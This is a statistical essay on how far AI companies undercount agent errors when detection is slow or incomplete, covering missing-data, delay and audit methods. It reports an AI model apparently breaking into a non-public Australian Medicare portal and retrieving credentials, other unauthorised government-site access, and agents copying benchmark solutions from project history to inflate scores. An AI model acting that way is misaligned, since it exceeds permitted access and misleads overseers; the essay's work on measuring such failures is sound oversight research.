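Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed a general method for separating rule violations from their detection. As Cohen describes it, one equation gives the probability of a violation and another gives the probability that an inspector detects it. The data still depend only on the product of these probabilities, but the two equations can contain different variables. If a variable such as the inspector's identity appears only in the detection equation, comparing otherwise similar cases shows how much it affects detection.

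These comparisons give relative detection probabilities, like the ratio of 2 to 5 to 9. The method relies on the form of its equations to obtain absolute probabilities. Suppose reviewers find 4 severe errors in a batch of 10,000 cases if they spend one hour on it, 6 if they spend two and 7 if they spend three. If each hour of work finds half of the remaining errors, the batch must contain 8. But reviewers might never recognise some errors, however long they looked. A batch with 80 severe errors, 72 of them unrecognisable, would produce the same counts.

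If the equations for violation and detection are both exponential, the recorded errors cannot determine the absolute level of either. An analyst can double every violation probability and halve every detection probability without changing the fit, as long as no probability exceeds 1. Feinstein (1991) writes in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* that this is the only parametric form for which absolute levels formally cannot be identified.

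Cohen disputes the theorem behind this claim and gives several counterexamples, including one that meets all the theorem's stated conditions. The simplest uses two straight-line equations, where the same doubling and halving works. In another, both equations have the same S-shaped form and contain the same variable. The analyst can swap them, and so cannot tell from the data whether violations are frequent but rarely detected or rare but usually detected. Cohen also shows that S-shaped equations with separate variables can fail if each variable takes only two values. A variable that affects only one of the equations and takes at least three values is usually enough to resolve the ambiguity.

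Feinstein used the method on random IRS audits of tax returns for 1982 and 1985. One equation describes how much income a taxpayer conceals, and the other what fraction of it the examiner finds. The model has a separate detection rate for each examiner who handled at least 15 of the returns (43 examiners in each year). It assumes that examiners never report evasion that did not happen. Examiners found about half of all evasion on average, but some were much better than others. Differences between examiners accounted for at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers. Total evasion was an estimated 1.94 times the detected amount in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, with 90% confidence intervals from about 1.6 to 2.4.

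An IRS estimate gives these figures some independent support. Feinstein estimated a tax gap of $47 billion for people who filed a return in 1982, and the IRS had estimated $46.2 billion. The IRS relied mostly on a 1976 study in which examiners with extra information rechecked some returns.

The model also gave overstated deductions a slightly lower detection rate than unreported income, which is hard to believe because overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect. If examiners actually found every overstated deduction, the multiplier for 1985 would be 2.77 instead of 1.96. Feinstein therefore advises caution about absolute detection rates and has more confidence in comparisons between examiners.

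Feinstein explains that the method can be seen as finding the best examiners in the data and judging the others against them. It therefore can't detect evasion that every examiner misses. In the later IRS audits that Guyton and colleagues studied, partnerships and S corporations were a shared blind spot. AI reviewers who all accept the same plausible mistakes would cause the same problem.

It can also be hard to find a variable that affects only detection. Cohen applied the method to 1,963 planned safety inspections of US paper manufacturers, using the time each case took to resolve as the detection variable. But a case may take longer because inspectors found more violations or because the site is more dangerous. Assigning reviewers at random avoids this problem, since the company decides who checks each case before anybody knows what is in it.

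### Assumptions that the data can contradict

No test can separate MAR from MNAR in general, but the data can contradict some specific assumptions. Nabi and Bhattacharya consider a medical database with gaps in both smoking status and bronchitis diagnoses. In their MNAR model, doctors are more likely to ask about smoking if they suspect bronchitis, and the decision to test for bronchitis depends on what the record already contains about smoking.

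If both variables are yes-or-no, this model has eight parameters: three for how common the combinations of smoking and bronchitis are, two for the recording of smoking and three for the recording of bronchitis. The observed data also have eight free proportions, and the model is saturated, meaning it places no restriction on them. If we also assume that bronchitis does not affect whether doctors record smoking, the model has seven parameters and the data can contradict it.

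To test the added assumption, the analyst weights the patients with a recorded bronchitis result, giving more weight to those whose results were less likely to be recorded. If bronchitis is associated with having a recorded smoking status in this weighted group, the assumption is wrong, provided the rest of the model is right. Nabi and Bhattacharya design tests for three broad classes of models, two of them MNAR. In one of these, missingness at each point in a study can depend on earlier recorded values and on later values that may be missing. In the other, the chance that a variable is missing can depend on any variable except itself. Both classes include saturated models with no testable implications, so a test is possible only when the analyst also rules out some of the dependence those models allow. Molenberghs and colleagues' theorem still holds, because some other MAR model will fit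 the data even if this one does not.

The most important question about an error log is whether an error's severity affects its chance of being recorded. *Multiple Imputation for Non-Monotone Missing Not at Random Binary Data* (Ren, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar question in a trial of patients with substance use disorder, in which 42% of participants missed at least one of six monthly assessments of drug use. The paper assumes that drug use in a given month does not affect whether that month's result is missing, once the analysis accounts for the other months' results and which of those are missing. Under that assumption, the observed data determine the full distribution of drug use, even though the data are missing not at random.

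But patients may skip an assessment because they used drugs that month, just as reviewers may miss an error because it is severe. Ren and colleagues therefore also describe how to repeat the analysis with different assumptions about how strongly drug use affects whether patients skip assessments, using a range suggested by experts. A company could do the same for the effect of severity on detection, but it couldn't determine from its log which range to use.

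## What if severe errors are only found later?

In this section, severity again means potential harm. The detection probability $d_s$ also depends on how long people have had to find an error. Somebody who counts the agent's errors in June will miss a tax mistake that an accountant doesn't find until October. If severe errors take longer to find than minor ones, the most recent failure rates are too low, especially for severe errors.

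### Recent months look safest

Suppose people discover each hidden minor error at a constant rate of 0.5 a month and each hidden severe error at 0.05 a month. The chance that somebody has found an error of severity $s$ by the time it is $t$ months old is

$$d_s(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_s t},$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the discovery rate. The average delay is $1/\lambda_s$, or 2 months for minor errors and 20 months for severe ones.

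| Age of error | Minor errors found | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 5% |
| 6 months | 95% | 26% |
| 12 months | over 99% | 45% |
| 24 months | over 99% | 70% |

If the agent makes 100 severe errors every month, the log will contain about 70 from two years ago, 26 from six months ago and 5 from last month. A chart of these counts would show severe errors falling by 93% over two years, although the actual rate had not changed. The counts of minor errors would be almost flat until the last few months, so they would not reveal the problem.

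Comparisons between versions have the same bias. Suppose an old version ran 18 months ago, a new one ran six months ago, and both made severe errors at the same rate. If people have found 59% of the old version's severe errors and 26% of the new one's, the new version looks less than half as dangerous. The company can make the comparison fairer by counting only errors found within six months of each run. This works if people find both versions' errors equally fast, but it leaves out about three quarters of the severe errors.

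### Why recorded delays are too short

If the company knew $\lambda_s$, it could divide each month's count by $d_s(t)$. An error is in the log only if its delay is shorter than its age, so the longest delays are missing from the data the company would naturally use to estimate $\lambda_s$. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Among errors made exactly six months ago, the minor ones in the log took an average of 1.7 months to find, and the severe ones took 2.9 months. The true averages are 2 and 20 months. An analyst who used the 2.9-month average would conclude that the log already contained 88% of the severe errors, and would estimate a total of about 30 instead of the true 100.

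Epidemiologists had this problem in the 1980s, when reports of AIDS cases often reached health authorities months after the diagnosis. Recent counts were incomplete, which could make the epidemic seem to be slowing. The methods that statisticians developed estimate how common each delay is using only cases old enough to have shown it. Here is the calculation for an invented log at the end of September:

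| Errors made in | Found in same quarter | Found one quarter later | Found two quarters later | Total in log | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| April–June | 20 | 10 | Not yet known | 30 | 40 |
| July–September | 20 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 20 | 40 |

The calculation starts with the longest delay, two quarters, which only the January–March errors are old enough to show. Ten of those 40 errors took two quarters to find, so people found 75% by the end of the next quarter. Errors from the first two quarters are old enough to show a delay of one quarter. People found 60 of them by the end of the next quarter, and 40 of those 60, or two thirds, in the same quarter. Multiplying two thirds by 75% gives 50% found in the same quarter. The company can therefore divide the latest count by 0.5 and the April–June count by 0.75, which gives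 40 errors in every quarter, although the uncorrected count had halved.

In general, if $F(x)$ is the chance of finding an error within $x$ quarters and $m$ is the longest delay that the log could show, then

$$\frac{F(x)}{F(m)} = \prod_{j=x+1}^{m} (1 - g_j).$$

Here $g_j$ is the share of errors with a delay of exactly $j$ quarters among errors that are at least $j$ quarters old and have a delay of at most $j$ quarters.

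The method estimates $F(x)$ only relative to $F(m)$. The table would be the same if the agent made 400 errors every quarter and nobody ever found 360 of them. Waiting would add columns for longer delays, but errors that nobody ever finds would not appear in any column.

A company could fit a curve to the recorded delays and extend it, but this works badly when discovery is slow. Severe errors found within six months would have an average delay of 2.85 months if the discovery rate were 0.05 a month, and 2.97 months if it were 0.01. The difference is less than four days, while chance would typically shift the average of 26 delays by about ten days. Yet 26 discovered errors would imply a total of 100 at the first rate and about 450 at the second.

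### The Medicare portal

The correction also requires the pattern of delays to stay the same over time, which is doubtful for AI incidents because a single event can prompt a search of old records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation (IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement). An experimental model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for Australian public health insurance statistics. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the system.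 OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered the June 18 intrusion on August 11, 54 days later, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. Without that attack, the delay could have been much longer, as it was for the January intrusion that Anthropic found in August. The Australian government does not seem to have noticed the intrusion on its own. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect it.

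The Australian authorities did not learn of the intrusion for another month. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The date of discovery, and so the delay, depends on whose log an analyst uses.

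As with Anthropic's intrusions, later information made this one look worse. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its September 28 statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Another June incident came to light even later. On September 29, OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed non-public historical data on bushfires through a New South Wales government website, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. An analyst measuring delays on August 12 could not have seen one this long, because it lasted at least 91 days and any June incident on record by August 12 had been discovered after at most 72.

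These cases show that discovery can be slow, but not that it is slower for severe incidents. Nothing suggests that the bushfire incident was worse than the Medicare one. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe that OpenAI has identified so far, and the victim disclosed it within days. But this ranking is subject to right truncation, since OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects the review to take months.

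The review also makes it hard to correct for delays. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025, and The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI is working backwards through its records month by month. The AIDS methods treat the oldest counts as the most complete, but if OpenAI began with the latest records, the oldest months will look safest until the review reaches them. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff. If so, staff will now find similar intrusions much faster, and a correction based on earlier delays would be too large.

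### When observation stops early

Observation can also stop before a failure happens. Suppose a company starts 100 deployments of an agent and wants to know how many will have a severe failure within a year. For now, assume people notice such failures at once. The company withdraws 40 deployments at month six, before any have failed. Ten of the remaining 60 then fail, and the other 50 reach one year without failing. The 40 withdrawn deployments are censored, which means the company knows only that they ran for six months without failing.

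The usual method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. It estimates the chance of lasting beyond time $t$ without a failure as

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{f_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the number of deployments that fail at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ is the number still under observation just before then. A withdrawn deployment counts towards $n_j$ until the company withdraws it. In the example, if the failures happen one at a time, the product is

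$$\frac{59}{60} \times \frac{58}{59} \times \cdots \times \frac{50}{51} = \frac{50}{60}.$$

The estimated failure rate is therefore 16.7%. Leaving out the 40 withdrawn deployments would give the same estimate, but only because none of the 100 failed before month six. If some had, the Kaplan–Meier estimator would also have used the months the withdrawn deployments ran safely.

The estimator assumes that censoring is non-informative, meaning that the withdrawn deployments would have failed at the same rate as the others. This assumption would be reasonable if the company withdrew them because of a budget cut. If it withdrew them because the agents had begun to ignore instructions, they would probably have failed more often. Given the data, the failure rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 40 withdrawn deployments would have failed, to 50%, if all of them would have.

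An agent that the company has switched off cannot fail, so 10% is the correct failure rate under the company's policy of withdrawing some deployments. But a customer who intends to run the agent for a full year whatever happens needs to know how many of the other 40 would have failed if they had kept running. If observation ended because somebody deleted the logs of those 40, the agents kept running and may have done harm that nobody recorded, so 10% is only a lower limit on the share that failed.

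After the intrusions, OpenAI paused training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models, so it stopped observing some of its systems for reasons related to risk. A Kaplan–Meier estimate of how often its models break into other systems would treat the paused models as no more dangerous than those still running. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations. A record of public use cannot include any failures from that version while OpenAI withholds it.

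### Observed times cannot reveal informative censoring

Without further assumptions, analysts cannot tell from the timing of withdrawals and failures whether the withdrawn deployments were riskier, as the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975. All four explanations in the table predict the same data: 40 withdrawals at month six, 10 later failures and 50 deployments that reach one year.

| What would have happened to the 40 withdrawn deployments | Failure rate within a year |
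|---|---|
| None would have failed | 10% |
| They would have failed at the same rate as the others | 16.7% |
| Half would have failed | 30% |
| All would have failed | 50% |

Tsiatis's result applies to any pattern of failure and censoring times. Let $T$ be the time at which a deployment would fail and $C$ the time at which observation would end. The data contain only the earlier of the two times and which event it was. An analyst can calculate the rates of failure and censoring at each moment among deployments still under observation, whatever the relationship between $T$ and $C$. A second population with these same rates, but in which failure and censoring are independent, would produce the same data.

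The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the failure rate for the second population, which is the true rate only if censoring is non-informative. More deployments would narrow the confidence interval around 16.7%, but the possible failure rates would still range from 10% to 50%.

### Weighting by the chance of remaining under observation

Records of what led to the withdrawals can help. Suppose the company noted which deployments had shown a warning sign, such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool, by month six:

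| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments at the start | 40 | 60 |
| Withdrawn at month six | 30 | 10 |
| Still under observation | 10 | 50 |
| Failed later | 5 | 5 |
| Weight | 4 | 1.2 |
| Failures after weighting | 20 | 6 |

Only a quarter of the deployments with a warning sign remained under observation, so each of these counts as four. Each remaining deployment without a warning sign counts as 1.2. After weighting, 26 of the 100 deployments fail, compared with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 16.7. This method is called inverse probability of censoring weighting. When censoring can happen at many times, the weight for deployment $i$ at time $t$ is

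$$w_i(t) = \frac{1}{\prod_{k \le t} P(\text{not censored in period } k \mid \text{observed until then}, H_{ik})},$$

where $H_{ik}$ is the recorded history of the deployment up to period $k$.

The weights remove the bias if, among deployments with the same recorded history, withdrawal is unrelated to later failure. This is the event-time equivalent of the missing at random (MAR) assumption. The analyst needs to know why the company withdrew each of the 40 deployments and which of the remaining 60 had shown the same warning signs. If engineers withdrew some deployments because of a suspicion they never recorded, the estimate will still be biased.

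The method also requires some deployments with each warning sign to stay under observation. If the company had taken the most cautious course and withdrawn all 40 deployments with a warning sign, it would have had none left to weight and no direct evidence of how dangerous the signs were. The estimate can also be unstable when only a few such deployments are left. If three of the ten had failed instead of five, the estimate would have been 18% instead of 26%.

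### Failures that have already happened

So far, we have assumed in the deployment example that people notice a failure immediately. If failures can stay hidden, a deployment that appears to be censored may already have failed.

*Parameter estimation in Cox models with missing failure indicators* (Brownstein, Cai and colleagues, 2013) deals with a similar problem in a study of a disorder of the jaw joints and muscles. The study enrolled 3,263 people without the disorder and asked them to complete a screening questionnaire every three months. Examining everyone would have cost too much, so clinicians were supposed to examine only those whose answers suggested the disorder. Only 404 of the 717 positive questionnaires led to a usable examination. Some people left before their appointment, and Brownstein and colleagues discarded the results of one examiner who had diagnosed far more cases than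 the others.

To fill in the 313 missing diagnoses, they used the completed examinations to estimate each unexamined person's probability of having the disorder, given their answers and other recorded information. They then drew a diagnosis for each person at random using that probability, repeated the process several times and combined the results. The method assumes that the data are missing at random (MAR).

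The method does not correct for people whose questionnaires wrongly suggested that they were healthy. Brownstein and colleagues treated such people as censored in their simulations, and acknowledged that this was incorrect. The screening rule in those simulations missed only about 5% of cases, which limits the resulting error. An AI company could use the same method for runs that an automated monitor flagged but nobody checked. But if the monitor flagged only 2% of severe errors, the method would leave out the other 98%, however well it filled in the missing results for flagged runs.

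For the same reason, some of the 50 deployments that reached one year may have failed unnoticed, as may some of the 40 that were withdrawn, before their withdrawal. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 50% to 100%. At a discovery rate of 0.05 a month, a severe failure at month nine has only a 14% chance of being discovered by month 12. The chance would be 53% by month 24 if the company had kept the logs needed to find it.

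## How much can be recovered by re-checking unflagged cases or planting known errors?

Some errors are never found, however long a company waits. The company can estimate how many by auditing a sample of unflagged runs, or by planting errors and counting how many the detectors find. In this section, severity means potential harm, except in the hospital studies, where it means actual harm.

### A random audit

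In the million-run example, the log contains 5,202 errors, which leaves 994,798 runs with no logged error. These runs contain 5,000 minor errors, 800 serious ones and 98 severe ones that went undetected. Suppose the company picks 10,000 of these runs at random for auditors to check. For now, assume that the auditors recognise every error and raise no false alarms.

Each unflagged run had about a 1% chance of selection, so every error in the sample stands for about 99.5 errors. More generally, if run $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of selection, the estimated number of hidden errors of severity $s$ is

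$$\hat{H}_s = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i},$$

where the sum covers the errors of that severity that the auditors found. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is correct on average because an error with selection probability $\pi_i$ enters the sum with that probability and then adds $1/\pi_i$, so its average contribution is exactly 1.

The company chooses the selection probabilities, so it doesn't need to know why the detectors missed these errors or whether they miss severe ones more often. In Rubin's terms, the company has made the missing verdicts missing at random (MAR) by design.

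| Severity | Hidden errors | Expected in audit | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,000 | 50 | 700 |
| Serious | 800 | 8 | 280 |
| Severe | 98 | 1 | 98 |

The audit gives a good estimate for minor errors, a rough one for serious errors, and a close to useless one for severe errors. The auditors have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors. Their estimate is zero if they find none, 99 if they find one, and 199 if they find two. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to check about 30,000 runs, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes a run.

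If an audit of 10,000 unflagged runs finds no severe errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 300 severe errors among all the unflagged runs. Before the audit, the log was compatible with a severe error in nearly every run.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. Doctors usually biopsy patients with an abnormal result and seldom anyone else, so few of the cases the test missed are ever found. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy makes the test look better at finding disease than it is. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

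Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Biopsies confirmed 55 cancers, 50 of them in patients with an abnormal scan, so the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers. But only a tenth of the patients with a normal scan had a biopsy. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. This raises the estimated number of cancers from 5 to 50 in the normal-scan group and from 50 to 67 in the abnormal-scan group. The estimated detection probability is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

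For a test with two possible results, this is equivalent to weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of having a biopsy. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, applied both methods to data on an early light-based test for breast cancer. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. Both methods reduced the estimated detection probability from 79% to 29%. The confidence intervals were wide, from 13% to 45% with one method and from 18% to 55% with the other.

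The correction fails if doctors choose which patients to biopsy for reasons that the analysis leaves out. A doctor might order a biopsy despite a normal scan because the patient has a lump. Such patients are more likely to have cancer than others with normal scans, so the analyst would overestimate the number of missed cancers. Begg and Greenes's method can take recorded reasons into account, and *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version for breast cancer that includes imaging and clinical information. A company that selects runs at random doesn't have this problem.

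Many error logs are an extreme case of verification bias. If a company investigates only flagged runs, it confirms only errors that a detector found, so its detectors appear to find 100% of errors.

The correction is also unstable when researchers find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies of patients with a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected detection probability would have been 87%, or 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published cervical cancer study that reported a corrected figure of 100% because the researchers found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

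The same thing happens in the audit of 10,000 runs. The log contains two severe errors, so the company would estimate $d_{severe}$ at 100% if the auditors found no severe errors, 2% if they found one and 1% if they found two. It should therefore publish the number of severe errors the auditors found alongside any corrected rate.

### Checking suspicious runs more often

The company can improve the audit by checking more of the runs that are likely to contain severe errors. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged runs look suspicious, perhaps because the agent had permission to make payments, and that they contain 90 of the 98 hidden severe errors. The table compares three ways to choose 10,000 runs:

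| Plan | Suspicious runs checked | Other runs checked | Severe errors expected | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | About 500 | About 9,500 | 1 | 98 |
| Half from each group | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9 | 48 |
| Suspicious runs only | 10,000 | 0 | 18 | 19 |

Under the second plan, the company counts each error from the suspicious group as 10 and each error from the other group as 189. The auditors are almost certain to find at least one severe error, and the estimate is as precise as one from a purely random audit of about 40,000 runs.

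The third plan's estimate leaves out every run that does not look suspicious, even though it seems more precise still. The average estimate would be 90 whether those runs contained 8 severe errors or 8,000. No weight can correct for this, because errors in runs that have no chance of selection never enter the sum. The company may also misjudge which runs are suspicious, since it learned what severe errors look like from the ones it had detected.

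Even the second plan gives only weak evidence about ordinary-looking runs. The auditors will usually find no severe errors in the 5,000 they check, which leaves an upper bound of about 570 severe errors across all ordinary-looking runs. To reduce that bound, a company has to check more of these runs.

A simulation by Cronin and Vickers shows that which patients are verified can matter more than how many. The test's true accuracy was 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When they verified 10% of 5,000 patients, spread fairly evenly over the test results, 95% of the estimates were between 0.68 and 0.82. When they verified 60% but almost nobody with a result in the lowest 40%, the range widened to between 0.55 and 0.82.

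Software can help decide which runs look suspicious. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares the actions of different groups of AI agents, such as different models on the same benchmark, and directs a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. In three collections of agent records, the reviewer would reach a confirmed case of misbehaviour within about four actions on average. Picking actions at random would take 6 to 23 times as long.

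Hodoscope also revealed that some agents on Commit0, a coding benchmark, had copied the original code from the project's history instead of writing their own. When the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw that allowed this, one model's score fell from 50% to 19%. This kind of copying is easy to overlook. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar case from another benchmark, it called the action routine until they told it what to look for.

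However, Hodoscope ranks actions without giving each one a probability of selection, so a reviewer who works down the list may find many errors but can't use them to estimate a failure rate. A company could use the list to divide its runs into groups and sample at random within each. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not stand out, and that Hodoscope loses much of its advantage when misbehaviour is equally common in every group. Some rare severe errors will therefore end up in the group with the lowest chance of selection.

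The same approach would strengthen a search like Anthropic's, in which about 98% of transcripts received only a first scan. If reviewers fully examined a random sample of those transcripts, they could estimate how many incidents the scan had missed.

### Errors that auditors also miss

Auditors do not recognise every error. If they recognise only half of the severe errors in the runs they check, the audit's estimate of hidden severe errors will average 49 instead of 98. Adding the two severe errors already in the log gives an estimated total of 51, when the true number is 100.

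Let $a_s$ be the chance that an auditor recognises an error of severity $s$ that the detectors missed. The expected value of the corrected rate is then

$$r_s\,[\,d_s + (1 - d_s)\,a_s\,].$$

This equals the true rate $r_s$ only if $a_s$ is 1 or the detectors missed nothing. If $a_s$ is 0, the audit leaves the detected failure rate unchanged. The bias now depends on what the auditors miss as well as what the detectors miss, and a larger audit will not reduce it. The random tax audits that missed concealed income had this problem.

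A good record on ordinary errors doesn't guarantee a high $a_s$, because the errors left for an audit to find have already escaped at least one check. If reviewers missed a false claim because it was plausible, auditors who read the same transcript may believe it too. Auditors are more likely to notice the error if they have evidence the reviewers lacked, such as bank records to check a payment the agent claimed to have made.

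False alarms can inflate an audit's estimate. If the auditors wrongly report a severe error in one of every 10,000 sound runs, the audit will contain about one false severe error, which adds about 99 to the estimate and roughly doubles it. Having a second person confirm each severe error is worthwhile, since there will be very few.

Auditors should also examine flagged and unflagged runs in the same way. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* points out that using different reference tests for the two groups can bias a study in either direction. For example, if an engineer spent a day on each flagged run and an auditor spent ten minutes on each unflagged one, the company would miss a larger share of the errors in the unflagged runs, and its detectors would look better than they are.

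### Harm that hospitals did not record

Hospitals have tested their usual methods of detecting harm from medical care against more thorough checks. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three methods using the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals. The first was voluntary reporting by staff, and the second was an automated screen of the codes hospitals record at discharge. The third was a chart review, in which trained staff looked for clues such as the use of an antidote, investigated each one, and had a doctor approve the result.

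| Harm to the patient | Chart review | Automated screen | Voluntary reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| Temporary, longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

Voluntary reports account for 1% of the events and the automated screen for 9%. Classen and colleagues conclude that neither seemed better at detecting the more severe events. But only 33 events caused worse than temporary harm, and staff reported only four events of any kind, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

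The chart review accounts for 90% of all events but only four of the eight deaths. The counts for the three methods add up to 393, which suggests no event appears under more than one method. If so, the chart review missed four deaths that the much cruder screen found. Eight deaths are too few to estimate a detection probability reliably, but an audit that finds most errors could still miss many of the worst ones.

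At one hospital, a separate team examined the patients' full medical, financial and administrative records. Of the patients this team found had been harmed, the chart review identified 95%, the automated screen 6% and voluntary reports none. Even full records omit harm that nobody wrote down, and Classen and colleagues describe their counts as a probable minimum. All of these researchers had links to the institute that developed the chart review method, and the institute paid for part of the study.

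The inspector general of the US health department has since worked in the opposite direction, checking whether hospitals' own systems had captured harm found by an independent review. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the systems had missed 49% of 266 harm events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals were no more likely to have captured severe events than temporary ones. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

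Staff left out 46% of the missing events because they did not consider them harm, so looking harder would not have put those events on record. AI companies could have the same disagreement if auditors count a misleading summary as an error and the usual reviewers do not. The audit would then raise the failure rate partly by changing the definition of an error, so the company should agree on a definition before the audit starts.

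### Planting known errors

Random audits are inefficient for rare errors because nearly every run the auditors check is sound. Planting errors takes fewer checks. If the company inserts 50 severe errors into otherwise sound runs and its detectors find 40, the estimate of $d_{severe}$ is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.66 to 0.90. Dividing the two real severe errors in the log by 0.8 then gives an estimated true total of 2.5.

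The true total in the example is 100, because the detectors find real severe errors with a probability of only 0.02. If they find planted errors with probability $p_s$, dividing the detected rate by $p_s$ gives an expected value of

$$r_s\,\frac{d_s}{p_s}.$$

In this case the estimate is too low by a factor of 0.8/0.02, or 40. Planting 5,000 errors would narrow the confidence interval to about 0.79–0.81, but the estimate would still be 40 times too low.

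Researchers have recently tested AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers, and the results depend heavily on how they made the errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them too easily for the test to be useful. Making better ones required deleting important information, so that a reviewer had to notice it was missing. In *ProReviewer* (2026), by contrast, the best AI reviewer found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. A journal couldn't use either test to calculate how many real errors its reviewers miss, because it doesn't know which planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

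The severity of a planted error is also easy to confuse with how obvious it is. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, for example, is subtle but could be fatal. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and grades the severity of its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Reviewers should find blatant errors more easily almost by definition, so a test with these grades can't show whether they find harmful errors more easily. To estimate $d_s$, a company needs to grade planted errors by the harm they could do, and include both subtle and obvious errors in each grade.

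### Making planted errors representative

Planted errors give the correct detection rate if detectors are, on average, as likely to find them as to find real errors of the same severity. The most convenient source of realistic errors is the company's own log, but it contains only detected errors, so planting copies of them would overestimate the detection rate.

A random audit is a better source of errors to copy. The company could copy both the errors in its log and those the auditors found, giving each audited error its Horvitz–Thompson weight so that hidden errors count in proportion to how often they occur. This still leaves out the kinds of error that auditors don't recognise. It also requires an audit large enough to find several severe errors, which removes much of the saving.

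If the company knows roughly what kinds of severe error occur, it can correct for a poor mix. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted errors were conspicuous, and the detectors found 38 of those, but only 2 of the 10 that read plausibly. If 90% of real severe errors read plausibly, the detection probability is

$$0.1 \times \frac{38}{40} + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{10} = 0.275,$$

and two detections imply about 7 severe errors instead of 2.5. That is closer to the true total of 100 but still far too low, because the real plausible errors are much harder to find than the planted ones.

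The detection rate for planted errors also depends on how the test is run. According to *FLAWS* (2025), an earlier study found that language models such as GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically to detect errors. Human reviewers may also become more alert if they know about the test or keep finding planted errors. For most papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* spreads the 12 errors over three copies, four per copy, which its authors consider closer to a typical paper. In the million-run example, severe errors occur once in 10,000 runs, and a test that planted them at that rate would be as slow as a random audit.

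Planting errors at a fixed rate can also put them in the wrong places. Adeniji and colleagues gave every calculator call the same chance of a fault, so agents that struggled and made more calls received more faults. They warn that this makes comparing runs with and without faults misleading. If a company planted errors at the same rate in every step of its agent's work, most of them would be in the long and difficult runs, whether or not real severe errors occur there.

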